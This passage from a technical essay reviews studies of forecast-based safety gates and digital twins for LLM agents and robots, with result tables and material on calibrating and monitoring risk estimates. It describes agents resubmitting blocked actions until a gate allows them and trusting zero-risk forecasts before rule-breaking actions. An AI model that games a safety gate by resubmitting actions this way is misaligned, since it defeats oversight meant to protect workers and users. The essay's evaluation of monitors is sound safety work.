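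The abstract also reports that some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, a figure that comes from a separate set of tests. In those tests, the models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures and could ask a video generator to show how a scene might change. Five of the nine models used the generator on fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it. Access to the generator hardly changed average accuracy. Ignoring it may have been sensible, since its images sometimes contained errors and many questions about a still picture need no simulation.

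Ignoring an exact clone is harder to justify. Qian and colleagues interpret the larger GPT models' infrequent use of the clone as overconfidence. However, Llama-4-Maverick simulated in nearly every episode and had the largest loss. Given how little these models gained from the clone, rarely using it was not obviously a mistake.

### How much of the change came from simulation

Some of the differences between modes have nothing to do with simulation. In the search for objects, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in about 1 episode in 300. Yet 15.3% of its episodes changed from failure to success, and 15.7% changed from success to failure, compared with the mode without a simulator. On one set of picture questions, about 13% of GPT-5's answers changed between right and wrong, although it never ran a simulation. Random variation between runs or the longer instructions that describe the tool could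 explain these changes.

This makes the paper's misuse rate of about 15% hard to interpret. It seems to be the share of game and robot episodes that went from success to failure when the simulator was available, which is about 14% based on the published tables. Another 11% went from failure to success, so the 3-point difference is a better measure of net harm. Llama-4-Maverick's loss is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's one-point gain is little evidence of a benefit, because about 64 episodes improved and 58 got worse.

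The turn limit may also have affected results in the required mode. Every episode ended after 15 turns at most, and each simulation seems to have used a turn. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations and 14.4 turns per episode in this mode, which left it about two turns for acting. Its success rate of 4% may therefore reflect the turn limit more than its ability to use forecasts. But GPT-5 still had about seven turns for acting, nearly as many as it used without a simulator, and it lost 9 points, so a shortage of turns is probably not the whole explanation.

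The turn limit also affects the finding that episodes with more simulations succeeded less often. The researchers take repeated calls as a sign of confusion, which may be right, but an episode that is going badly also lasts longer, so the agent has more chances to simulate.

### Where the agents went wrong

To find out why outcomes changed, Qian and colleagues studied 60 cases by hand and listed eight reasons why a simulation might help and eight why it might hurt. GPT-4o then labelled all the cases by comparing each episode with its counterpart from the mode without a simulator. Its main reason matched the researchers' in 82% of the 60 cases. Since many outcomes changed without any simulation, GPT-4o must sometimes have assigned a reason to a difference that was only noise. The categories are still useful as a list of what to look for, and they fall into three stages.

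- Choosing what to simulate. Agents skipped simulations that could have helped, ran needless ones, or described what they wanted too vaguely.
- Interpreting the result. In the picture questions, a vague request often produced an ambiguous image, which then misled the model that had asked for it.
- Acting on it. In the games and robot tasks, agents often repeated the same moves or kept revising their plans without making progress.

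When simulation helped with the picture questions, it mostly did so by confirming the model's guess. This causes trouble when the guess is wrong, because the model may prompt the simulator for a scene that matches its mistake and then treat the resulting image as proof.

An agent that uses a twin to confirm a plan it has already chosen can miss the plan's risk, even if the twin is perfect. Suppose the loading-bay robot settles on the fast crossing behind the forklift, simulates it once and sees no collision. A crossing with a 2% risk of collision passes this test 98% of the time, and one with a 0.1% risk passes it 99.9% of the time. If half the bay's crossings were of each kind, one run without a collision would lower the chance that this is the riskier kind only from 50% to 49.5%.

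Qian and colleagues recommend that agents simulate several possibilities and compare them, instead of testing only the one they favour. They also suggest training agents to use simulators by rewarding varied and useful requests and penalising repeated ones. They did not test either proposal.

### Advice compared with a gate

Qian and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, which is only indirectly about safety. Zhao and colleagues measured safety as well, with four newer models. They also used three settings, in which the agent had no forecasts, could ask for a forecast and then act freely, or had to submit its actions to a gate. When the gate blocked an action, it returned the forecast, and the agent proposed a revised action for another check. The forecasts came from a language model that worked much as SafePred's world model does. In the main tests, the same model chose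 the actions and, in separate calls, forecast their consequences.

The researchers used two benchmarks. The first, HarnessAudit, contains digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, with rules about which tools and records an agent may use and where information may go. Its safety adherence score starts at 100 and loses points for each violation, up to a cap for each type of rule. A separate task completion score gives partial credit.

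| Model, on digital workflows | Safety adherence: no forecast | Safety adherence: optional forecast | Safety adherence: gate | Task completion: no forecast | Task completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

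The gate raised safety adherence for all four models, but GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra also completed noticeably less of their work. Optional forecasts changed little. The paper gives no margins of error for its scores, but its three separate results for Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts range from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than that variation, while the gains of 8 points for Qwen and 10 for GLM are clearly larger.

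In the other benchmark, IS-Bench, agents do simulated household jobs, such as cleaning an electric fan. The main safety measure here is confirmed safe success, the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and was shown to have met the safety requirements.

| Model, on household tasks | Confirmed safe success: no forecast | Confirmed safe success: optional forecast | Confirmed safe success: gate | Task success: no forecast | Task success: gate |
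|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 97.5% | 94.0% |

The agents nearly always finished the task, but the benchmark could seldom confirm that they had done so safely. A gate could therefore have helped a lot, but it helped only Gemini. The scores also vary considerably by chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a forecast when it had the option, yet its confirmed safe success was 5.5 points lower than without the option. GLM's 7-point loss with the gate is therefore weak evidence of harm, but Gemini's gain of nearly 13 points is more convincing evidence of a benefit.

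The choice of measure can reverse a result. Confirmed safe success counts a run as a failure if the benchmark cannot determine whether it was a safe success. A second measure excludes such runs, and by that measure GPT-5.6-Terra improved from 29.4% without the gate to 31.6% with it. Results on the two measures together imply that the share of runs the benchmark could judge fell from about 93% without the gate to 82% with it.

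When forecasts were optional, agents requested at least one in 25–47% of the digital runs but only 0–16% of the household runs. This is consistent with the finding that models often neglect a simulator, but it is not a direct replication because the models, tasks and forecasts were all different. In the digital workflows, agents changed their next action after 88–95% of traceable consultations. However, the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was only 0–20%, so a changed action doesn't show that the forecast worked.

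A gate that uses the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, so Zhao and colleagues tried two other forecasters with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent. The gate raised safety adherence by 2.7 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 8.3 when Qwen was its own forecaster. Using a different model is evidently not enough to make a better gate, but the forecasters may also have differed in skill, so this does not show that independence is useless.

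### The token cost of gating

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. The average token use per task was as follows.

| Setting | Digital workflows | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 134,711 | 44,681 |
| Optional forecast | 288,096 | 45,675 |
| Gate | 850,448 | 140,806 |

The gate used 6.31 times as many tokens as the agent alone on digital workflows and 3.15 times as many on household tasks. At one dollar per million tokens, a digital task would cost 13 cents without the gate and 85 cents with it. The increase is large because every check resends the history and the rules to the forecaster, and every blocked action leads to a revision and another check. Optional forecasts added almost no tokens on household tasks because the agents rarely requested them.

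SafePred reports a much smaller increase on OS-Harm, where the amount of text less than doubled. Part of the difference may arise because SafePred limits the history in each forecast to seven recent steps. Builders should measure the increase on their intended tasks, particularly long ones.

### Forecasts of later steps

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents. They stopped each recorded run at some action and asked seven models whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The questions reached up to six actions ahead on the digital workflows and up to three on the household tasks, counting the current action as the first. Their main result is about recall, the share of rule-breaking actions that the forecaster flags.

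For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, though accuracy could stay high because most actions were harmless. Some models recovered at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict the environments that agents work in, kept fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly. Working through the intermediate steps did not reliably help. With Qwen3.5-27B and the full set of rules, working through the steps gave lower recall six actions ahead than judging the action directly.

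These tests are harder than what a gate has to do in two ways. The forecaster has to predict both the agent's next action and its consequences, so an unexpected choice by the agent counts as a failed forecast. It also has to identify the exact step. In an example from the paper, an agent inspects a report, drafts a summary, publishes a version that contains personal details and then acknowledges the result. A forecaster that predicts the violation at the fourth action instead of the third is counted wrong twice, though its warning would have been just as useful to a gate. The drop in recall is still a concern for any gate that relies on a language model to predict delayed harm, such as a Python upgrade that breaks a backup script during the night.

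### Altered forecasts

In the most revealing experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts before they reached the gate. In the "full inversion" condition, they reversed each verdict, so the gate blocked actions the forecaster had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. In another, they replaced the forecasts with the results of running each proposed action in a sandbox. Each cell in the table gives safety adherence followed by task completion.

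| Information behind the gate | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Ordinary forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three agents got their best safety scores with inverted forecasts, but they completed almost nothing. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a gate that reverses a reasonably good forecaster blocks most of what the agent tries. An agent that never opens the confidential records, for example, cannot send them to the wrong person. A safety score therefore means little without the completion score, and a useful gate has to do better than one that simply blocks many actions.

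Four milder alterations removed the explanation, damaged it, or replaced it with filler or unrelated text. With unrelated text, Qwen's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist without valid predictions, but this seems too strong, because all four alterations kept the forecaster's original judgement of whether the action was risky and changed mainly the text around it. An agent given that judgement without a proper explanation can still avoid the forbidden action, but it has less help in finding a permitted one. This fits the earlier evidence that much of SafePred's benefit comes from its advice. The results also varied by model. Gemini's safety adherence and task completion both fell when the explanation was removed, damaged, or replaced with unrelated text.

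The sandbox results also differ between models. For Qwen and GLM, running the action in the sandbox gave about the same safety adherence as predicting its effects, which suggests that poor predictions were not their main problem. For Gemini, the sandbox raised safety adherence by 10 points over ordinary forecasts and slightly increased completion, so better information about consequences can help at least some agents.

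Even with a sandbox, every agent broke rules. According to the paper, this is because a correct result for one action does not make later decisions safe. But a gate that tests each action should also test the later ones, so some of the violations probably came from actions that the gate did not check, or from rules that the sandbox's safety checks did not cover. For example, a sandbox can show that an agent opened a customer's file without showing that the agent had no legitimate reason to open it.

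### Zero risk as reassurance

The paper includes seven traces, which are records of an agent's written reasoning, actions and results. In one, an agent has prepared a compliance report. It asks for a forecast before filing because filing is irreversible and a check takes little effort. The forecaster finds no violations and gives a risk score of zero. The agent cites this as a reason to file the report, then files it. The benchmark records a violation of an access rule.

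The agent was right to ask for a forecast before an irreversible step, and it followed the forecast it got, but it gave too much weight to a prediction of zero risk. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposed actions break a rule, and the forecaster flags 60% of those and raises no false alarms. After a forecast of zero risk, the chance of a violation is still about 4%, down from 10%. An agent that treats that chance as zero may skip checks it would otherwise have made.

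In two other traces, agents repeated a prepared action after a zero-risk forecast. One of those runs included a violation. In the other, the agent had already verified its claims and the benchmark found nothing wrong, so trusting the forecast did no harm.

In one household trace, the agent has to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocks the first attempt and returns advice to switch off the strip. The agent tries, but the simulator does not allow that strip to be switched off. When the agent proposes pouring again, the forecaster estimates the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the gate allows the action even though the hazard has not changed. The strip is still live, and the run fails both its safety check and its task check. The same danger arises when an agent may resubmit rejected crossings until one passes.

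These traces show that agents can use a forecast as reassurance, but seven selected cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its choice.

### The developers' results

These findings look much less favourable than those reported by the guardrails' developers. SafePred raised rule-following and task completion on OS-Harm, while the gate in Zhao and colleagues' study raised completion by at most a tenth of a point. The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies differed in several conditions.

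The most important difference is probably how much room the agents had to improve. SafePred's agent, GPT-4o, completed only 22% of its tasks without help, so advice from a larger model could correct many failures. In the digital workflows, the agents already scored between 84 and 90 for completion, and the advice usually came from the same model that was acting. A gate can do little to improve such an agent's decisions, but it can still interrupt the agent at many points.

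The threats also differed. Prompt injections make up all of WASP and part of OS-Harm, and it may be easier for a forecaster to recognise that obeying a planted message would mean abandoning the task than to notice that a record belongs to a neighbouring case. The measures differed as well, since SafePred's evaluation used the share of runs that followed the rules, so one small violation made the whole run count as a failure, while the safety adherence score only deducts a penalty.

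Training may explain why JANUS benefited from its forecasts. Its developers trained the guard to write forecasts that improved its judgements, while the models in the two critical studies received only instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested a gate modelled on SafePred, so their results do not directly apply to JANUS, SafeMCP or DreamGuard, which connect forecasts to decisions in other ways.

The gate improved safety on digital workflows, which supports the developers' main claim, and the researchers who found this were not promoting a guardrail of their own. The household results give reason to doubt that such gains will carry over to every kind of task.

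### Physics-based twins

Neither study tested a twin like the one in the loading bay. Qian and colleagues' clones included a robot arm and rooms with obstacles, but they copied one simulation into another, so they had no model discrepancy. In the household tasks, a language model made the forecasts, and the physics simulator only carried out the actions. No agent in either study received a collision probability from hundreds of rollouts.

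The results also do not apply to a robot that uses ordinary code to compare a risk estimate with a limit. The consequence engine's controller, for example, cannot skip the simulator or misread an image. A builder who connects a language model to a physics-based twin can keep that advantage by having fixed code run the rollouts and enforce the limit. The language model would still choose which crossings to propose, and it could keep proposing them until one passed.

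### People who read forecasts

With some twins, a person decides what to do with the forecast. There is little direct evidence about people who approve an agent's actions based on simulated outcomes, but research on related tools shows both too much trust and too little. *Trust me, I'm a twin* (2025), a short report from the Centre for People-Led Digitalisation in Bath, found that participants placed high trust in digital twins even for uses that are not yet feasible. It recommends explaining what a particular twin can do and how its developers validated it.

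Visible mistakes can lower trust in a model. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, describes operators who came to trust a model less after often seeing its predictions disagree with the actual condition of batteries. Errors in a collision forecast are harder to notice because collisions are rare. If the twin puts the risk of collision at 0.1% per crossing and the true risk is 0.5%, the supervisor will see about 200 crossings on average before the first collision.

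Seeing an aid make mistakes may also correct only part of people's overreliance on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while others only heard that it might fail. The first group relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but was just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. By analogy, a supervisor who has seen the twin miss a pedestrian might watch the bay more closely but still accept the twin's mistaken account of which crossing is safe.

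People can also make too little use of a good forecast. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a tool that gives the probability of meeting hazardous weather along a flight path. With the most accurate version, the error in people's own probability judgements, measured as the average squared difference from what happened, was 41% lower than without the tool. With a version closer to the accuracy of current weather forecasts, it was only 7% lower. Even with the most accurate version, people's judgements were much less well calibrated than the tool's.

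*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that making automation more transparent helped people use its advice more accurately, but displaying its confidence did not. Large numbers of rollouts may also add to false confidence. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* argues this but does not test it. It describes the output of repeated simulations as "instrument readings, not empirical frequencies" and warns that they can give doctors an illusion of experimental control. A supervisor who sees "10,000 runs, no collisions" on a screen could easily mistake it for a record of 10,000 real crossings.

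## Checking risk estimates against real outcomes

A supervisor who sees a collision risk of 0.1% needs a reason to believe it. Engineers divide the checks into three parts, which the National Academies define. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the model's equations. Validation checks how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the predictions could be and how much each source of uncertainty contributes.

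For the forklift on a dry floor, verification would confirm that the code returns a stopping distance of 0.76 m at 3 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.6. Validation would require measuring how far the real forklift travels before it stops. Uncertainty quantification would give a range of distances, because nobody knows the friction exactly. A twin needs all three repeatedly because the real system, the sensors, the model and the decisions keep changing. If the warehouse fits new tyres to the forklift, earlier braking tests may no longer apply.

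### Replaying recorded situations

Before using the twin, the builder can test it on situations with known outcomes. Chen and colleagues describe the usual method, in which developers replay the real machine's control actions in the virtual model and compare the simulated response with the measured one.

1. Choose recorded crossings that nobody used to fit the twin's parameters.
2. Set the twin to the state at the start of each crossing, using only data that the robot had at that moment.
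3. Apply the robot's recorded commands, and compare the simulated paths, stopping distances and smallest gaps with the real ones.
4. Repeat the crossing with the twin's copy of the policy choosing the commands, which tests the copy as well.
5. Store the twin's risk estimate next to what really happened.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If the builder smooths the camera data over the whole recording, the estimate of the forklift's starting speed will partly depend on how the forklift moved later, and the twin will seem more accurate in the replay than it could be in live use.

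Recordings also cover only the conditions that occurred. The builder should therefore stage crossings with a wetter floor, a heavier crate or a different driver, and check the twin on those too. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, took a similar approach to testing a video generator that simulates a two-armed robot, comparing its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. In some trials, the researchers changed the background, added soft toys as distractions, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. They made each change in an image, ran the simulation from that image, and then built the same scene in the real world.

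For the policy the researchers examined most closely, the simulator predicted fairly well which changes would hurt performance most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. However, the predicted rates were too low in both familiar and altered scenes. The researchers also used the simulator to search for unsafe behaviour in scenes with hazards, and reproduced some of it on the real robot. A simulator can therefore help find real dangers even when its probabilities are wrong.

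A high correlation can hide large errors. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a publicly available video model, fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks, on eight policies for a robot arm. The model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, yet they were between 12 and 18.3 percentage points too low for the three best policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the opposite error in other video models, which sometimes showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. By the line fitted to their results, a policy that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. That is a bad pattern for a gate, because the estimates are most optimistic about the actions most likely to fail. (Both papers took their "true" rates from a conventional simulator, so the models' errors on real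 robots could be larger.)

A correct overall rate may also hide errors about individual actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) ran six policies on real robots in the same 90 situations and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. This correlation is high, but it compares totals. Suppose a policy fails in 20 of the 90 situations, and the simulator predicts 20 failures, all in other situations. The success rates match exactly, but a gate based on those predictions would block 20 harmless actions and allow all 20 failures. Anyone building a gate therefore has to compare predictions with outcomes for each action.

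These comparisons often use few real trials. *PlayWorld* compared 50 simulated runs of each policy with 20 real ones. If a policy succeeds in half of 20 runs, the standard error of its success rate is 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would often seem to be off by that much. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 starting positions per task, all drawn from the simulator's training range. The simulator's predictions were still slightly too optimistic on three of the four tasks.

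### Scoring 10,000 actions

Suppose the robot makes 10,000 crossings with the gate switched off, in an area closed to people, where the only possible harm is a dropped crate. The twin estimates the risk of each crossing beforehand, and the robot drops a crate on 50 of them.

A predictor that labels every crossing "safe" would be right about the other 9,950, and so 99.5% accurate, but it would miss every harm. The twin does better. The results below are grouped by its estimates.

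| Estimated risk | Crossings | Harms expected from the estimate | Harms observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 9,760 | 2 | 10 | 0.10% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 18 | 9% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 22 | 55% |

A gate that blocked everything in the lower two rows would flag 240 crossings, of which 40 are harmful. Four measures help judge these results.

- Recall is the share of harmful actions that the gate flags. Here it is 40 of 50, or 80%. For the predictor that always says "safe", it is zero.
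- Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. Here it is 40 of 240, or about 17%, so five out of six alarms are false.
- The calibration curve plots the observed rate of harm in each group against the estimated risk. For a perfectly calibrated twin, every point lies on the diagonal.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Lower is better. The twin scores 0.0036, and the predictor that always says "safe" scores 0.0050.

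The twin raises 200 false alarms and misses 10 harms, so its accuracy is 97.9%. By that measure, it would rank below a predictor that never predicts harm.

The Brier score is more informative, but it can be insensitive to serious errors when harms are rare. In the first row of the table, the true rate of harm is about five times the estimate. This is probably the twin's most serious error, because the gate would admit these crossings. Yet correcting those estimates from 0.02% to 0.1% would improve the Brier score by less than one part in 5,000. A logarithmic score would improve by about 5%, because it penalises a harm much more heavily when the estimated probability was close to zero.

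The error is just as hard to see on an ordinary calibration curve, because 0.02% and 0.1% both look like zero on a scale that runs to 100%. The builder should plot the curve on logarithmic axes or compare the number of harms expected among the admitted actions with the number observed. If two harms were expected, ten would almost never occur by chance.

### How many actions are enough

Suppose the twin estimates a 0.1% risk of harm for each slow crossing along the wall, and the builder wants to know whether the true risk is 0.5%. If the robot makes 200 of these crossings without harm, that is only weak evidence that the lower figure is right, because the chance of 200 harmless crossings is 82% at a risk of 0.1% and still 37% at 0.5%.

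Reliably telling a 0.1% risk of harm per crossing from a 0.5% risk takes about 1,830 crossings. Over that many, the robot would have 1.8 harmful crossings on average if the risk is 0.1%, and 9.2 if it is 0.5%. If the builder concludes that the risk is 0.5% whenever there are five or more harmful crossings, the conclusion will be wrong about 4% of the time when the risk is actually 0.1%, and about 5% of the time when it is 0.5%. At 100 crossings a day, the test takes a little over 18 days. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take nearly 16,000 crossings, or more than five months.

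These figures are valid only if the crossings are independent. If the floor was wet on only one of those days, the 100 crossings made that day all tested the same wet floor, so they give much less evidence about wet floors in general than crossings on 100 different wet days would.

The larger difficulty is that this kind of test requires counting actual harms, and nobody would accept nine collisions with people to learn that the twin's estimate was wrong. For cars, *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* instead measures how close a vehicle comes to an accident. It uses the smallest distance to other road users and the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if speeds and directions stay the same. A forklift 6 m away and closing at 3 m/s has a time to collision of 2 s.

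Near misses provide data much faster than collisions. If the robot collides with someone in 0.1% of crossings but passes within 30 cm of someone in 4%, then 500 crossings contain about 20 close passes and probably no collision. After a few days, the builder can compare the number of close passes the twin predicted with the number that occurred. The driving framework also turns each near miss into a test case, which developers can replay and vary after every software change. The framework's evaluation used only simulation, so it did not show that the framework predicts accidents on real roads.

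The main limitation is that near misses and collisions may have different causes. A twin could predict close passes well but still misjudge how many become collisions, since that may depend on how a person reacts in the last half second. Some accidents, such as a stack of pallets falling on the robot, may have no near misses before them.

### Actions the gate has blocked

Once the gate is on, the robot no longer carries out the actions that the gate blocks. In the example, the log would contain 9,760 completed crossings, ten of which caused harm, and 240 blocked crossings with no outcome. The builder could not tell the 200 false alarms from the 40 prevented harms, and so could not calculate precision or recall.

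The builder needs a way to find out what the blocked actions would have done. A drop in accidents does not solve this problem, because a gate that blocked half of all crossings at random would also prevent about half of the harms.

When failures do little harm, the simplest way to check risk estimates is to record the gate's decisions without enforcing them. *OA-WAM* (2026) describes a robot controller that tries to recover when its predictions fail. The developers set the threshold for recovery using 400 episodes with recovery switched off, so they could see how each episode ended without it.

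In simulation, researchers can also run the same situation twice. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that determines during a task whether a robot continues with its plan or makes a new one. The study matched runs that used the check with runs that did not, keeping the task and random starting conditions the same. The runs without the check failed 77.8% of the time where the check had triggered a new plan, and 31.6% of the time where it had let the robot continue. The check was clearly informative, but more than a fifth of its alarms were for runs that would have succeeded anyway, and it missed many failures.

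The builder of a software agent can run blocked actions in a sandbox after the agent has moved on. If there are too many to run, a random sample is better than a hand-picked one because it gives an unbiased estimate of the share of false alarms. However, it is easier to confirm harm in a sandbox than to rule it out, because the sandbox lacks outside services and the trial may end before a delayed failure appears.

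Physical robots need controlled trials. The builder could test some blocked crossings with a foam dummy in place of the worker, although a dummy does not step aside or walk into the robot's path. The trials are also slow, and there are too few of them to check small probabilities. If 30 trials end without a collision, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 10% on the risk. That would show that an estimate of 50% was too high, but not whether an estimate of 2% was right.

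### Watching for divergence during use

While the robot is moving, it can compare the twin's predictions with what happens. If they diverge, the forecast that justified the action may no longer apply, and the robot should stop or simulate again.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the 2024 study of a robot on a fixed route, was an early test of this idea. Before setting off, the robot ran ten rollouts in a detailed simulator to predict a range of positions for each second of the journey. Once a second, it scored how surprising its real position was by calculating the probability, under the forecast, of a position at least that far from the expected one. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1 m, the score is 0.32 when the robot is 1 m from its expected position and 0.05 when it is 2 m away. The robot calculated a score for each of its three coordinates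 and used the lowest.

The researchers tested three conditions, with 20 runs of each in simulation and 20 on a real wheeled robot. In the first, the world model included an area that would disturb the robot's movement. In the second, the area was present but missing from the world model. In the third, an obstacle missing from the world model blocked the route. In the real-robot runs, sandbags caused the disturbance and a cardboard box was the obstacle.

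| Condition | Average score, simulated robot | Average score, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected disturbance | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The score fell whenever the world model was wrong, but much less on the real robot. The high scores with an accurate model also suggest that the monitor was lenient. If the predicted spread matched the robot's real errors, the score for each coordinate would average 0.5, so a score of 0.88 implies that the predicted spread was much larger than the real errors. In one set of tests, the researchers kept the spread at 1 m or more. With a 1 m spread and a threshold of 0.05, the robot could be almost 2 m off course before the monitor reacted, which is too far in a bay with people in it.

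When the score fell below a threshold, the robot ran new rollouts and recalculated its confidence of finishing within 60 s of driving. The comparison took 0.003 s, while the new rollouts took 46 s on average. Higher thresholds triggered new rollouts more often, which kept the confidence more current but used more computing time. The forklift could travel 138 m in 46 s, so the loading-bay robot would have to stop somewhere safe before it simulated again.

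In a demonstration with ten runs, the real robot met an unexpected box, reported "very bad confidence", and waited for a supervisor to drive it around the box. It then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The supervisor was one of the researchers, and markers on the box helped the robot recognise it. More importantly, the study measured the accuracy of the updated confidence by comparing it with confidence that the robot recalculated continuously using the same simulator. The study therefore shows that the trigger can save computing, but not that the simulator's confidence matched how often the robot succeeded.

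### Faster monitors and what they trigger

Later work has made the comparison more detailed. Wang and colleagues tested a system that plans up to 64 small movements at a time and predicts the images its cameras should record along the way. During the movements, a check compares the predicted images with the real ones, taking into account the remaining plan and the instruction, to determine whether the system should continue. Each check takes 0.015 s.

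On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the system succeeded 75% of the time. The same robot succeeded 62% of the time when it carried out all 64 movements before replanning, and 66% when it replanned after every 16. Across 50 simulated tasks, the system's gain over always carrying out 64 movements was only 1.4 percentage points in standard scenes and 0.8 points in randomly varied ones, so the benefit may depend heavily on how often reality departs from the plan.

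On the five hardest simulated tasks, removing the predicted images from the check lowered success from 76.4% to 71.6%, and removing the real image lowered it to 72.4%. Both figures are below the 74% that the robot achieved with no check. This suggests that the benefit comes from comparing the predicted and real images, although with 500 runs per version, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The developers acknowledge that the failures in their training data may not cover everything that goes wrong in practice.

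*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of this kind with a forecast. One part of its monitor uses the current image to estimate whether the robot is already failing, and another predicts whether the proposed action will lead to failure. The loading-bay robot could use both, because a forecast may miss a problem that is obvious once it has begun.

The prediction has to be for the action the robot takes. The forecast in *OA-WAM* doesn't depend on which movements the policy selects, so a mismatch may mean only that the robot did something different. A twin that simulates each candidate action separately avoids this problem, as long as the robot compares the outcome with the rollouts of the action it chose.

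A fixed threshold for errors may cause too many alarms in some conditions and too few in others. *EWAM* (2026) adjusts the threshold according to how much recent errors have varied. This reduces false alarms when the measurements are noisy, but it could also let larger errors pass just as the twin becomes less reliable. For example, if a wet floor makes the robot's stopping distances erratic, the threshold will rise. Partly for this reason, a builder should also have fixed triggers. *EWAM* responds to a collision or an empty gripper whatever the threshold.

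Small errors that persist need a different test. Suppose the robot begins to stop 5 cm past the predicted point every time. The monitor misses this if it reacts only to errors above 10 cm. A cumulative sum, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues list for detecting gradual change, adds up the part of each error that exceeds a small allowance. With an allowance of 3 cm, each stop adds 2 cm, and the total reaches 10 cm after five stops. Such methods react only after the predictions have become worse. Comparing inputs, such as the number of people in the bay, with their earlier values can give a warning sooner, but some changes in the inputs will not affect the risk.

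An agent can respond to an alarm in other ways than running new rollouts. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), the robot lists the results it expects from each step and by default stops if one of them does not occur. For example, if it lifts two blocks it believed were glued together and they separate, its model of the glue is wrong. The agent can then change its plan, gather more information, re-estimate the model's parameters or rewrite part of the simulator.

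A revised simulator may be worse than the old one. Chen and colleagues note that many systems start using an updated model without testing it, on the assumption that it has improved. They describe a safer arrangement in which the old model keeps making decisions while developers update a copy and test it on new data. The copy replaces the old model only if it passes. The loading-bay twin could also replay its stored near misses before it approves another crossing, since there is no hurry while the robot is stopped.

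### Rare states

Even months of close agreement between a twin and the real system may provide little evidence about the states in which accidents happen. Chen and colleagues point out that a twin in use receives data only from the conditions the real system passes through, which may be a narrow range. The National Academies list validation beyond the observed conditions as an area that needs more research.

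Two twins of the loading bay could be identical except that in one the forklift driver reverses without looking in 1 of 1,000 crossings, as he does in reality, and in the other he never does. They would make practically the same predictions for the other 999 crossings, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 real crossings will include no such reversal. In that case, comparing predicted and real positions would give no reason to prefer the correct twin.

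The gate makes this evidence even scarcer because, if it works, it keeps the robot away from the forklift whenever a reversal seems likely. The robot therefore seldom records how the driver behaves when something is behind him. Divergence monitoring does not make up for the missing evidence, because the wrong twin would match the camera footage until the forklift began to reverse. The alarm would then help only if the robot still had time to get out of the way.

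The builder should therefore report the twin's results separately for each important situation, along with how many times it occurred. In 10,000 crossings, the driver would reverse without looking about ten times. Even if the twin predicted all ten correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate in this situation would be 26%.

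## Setting the rule for acting on an estimate

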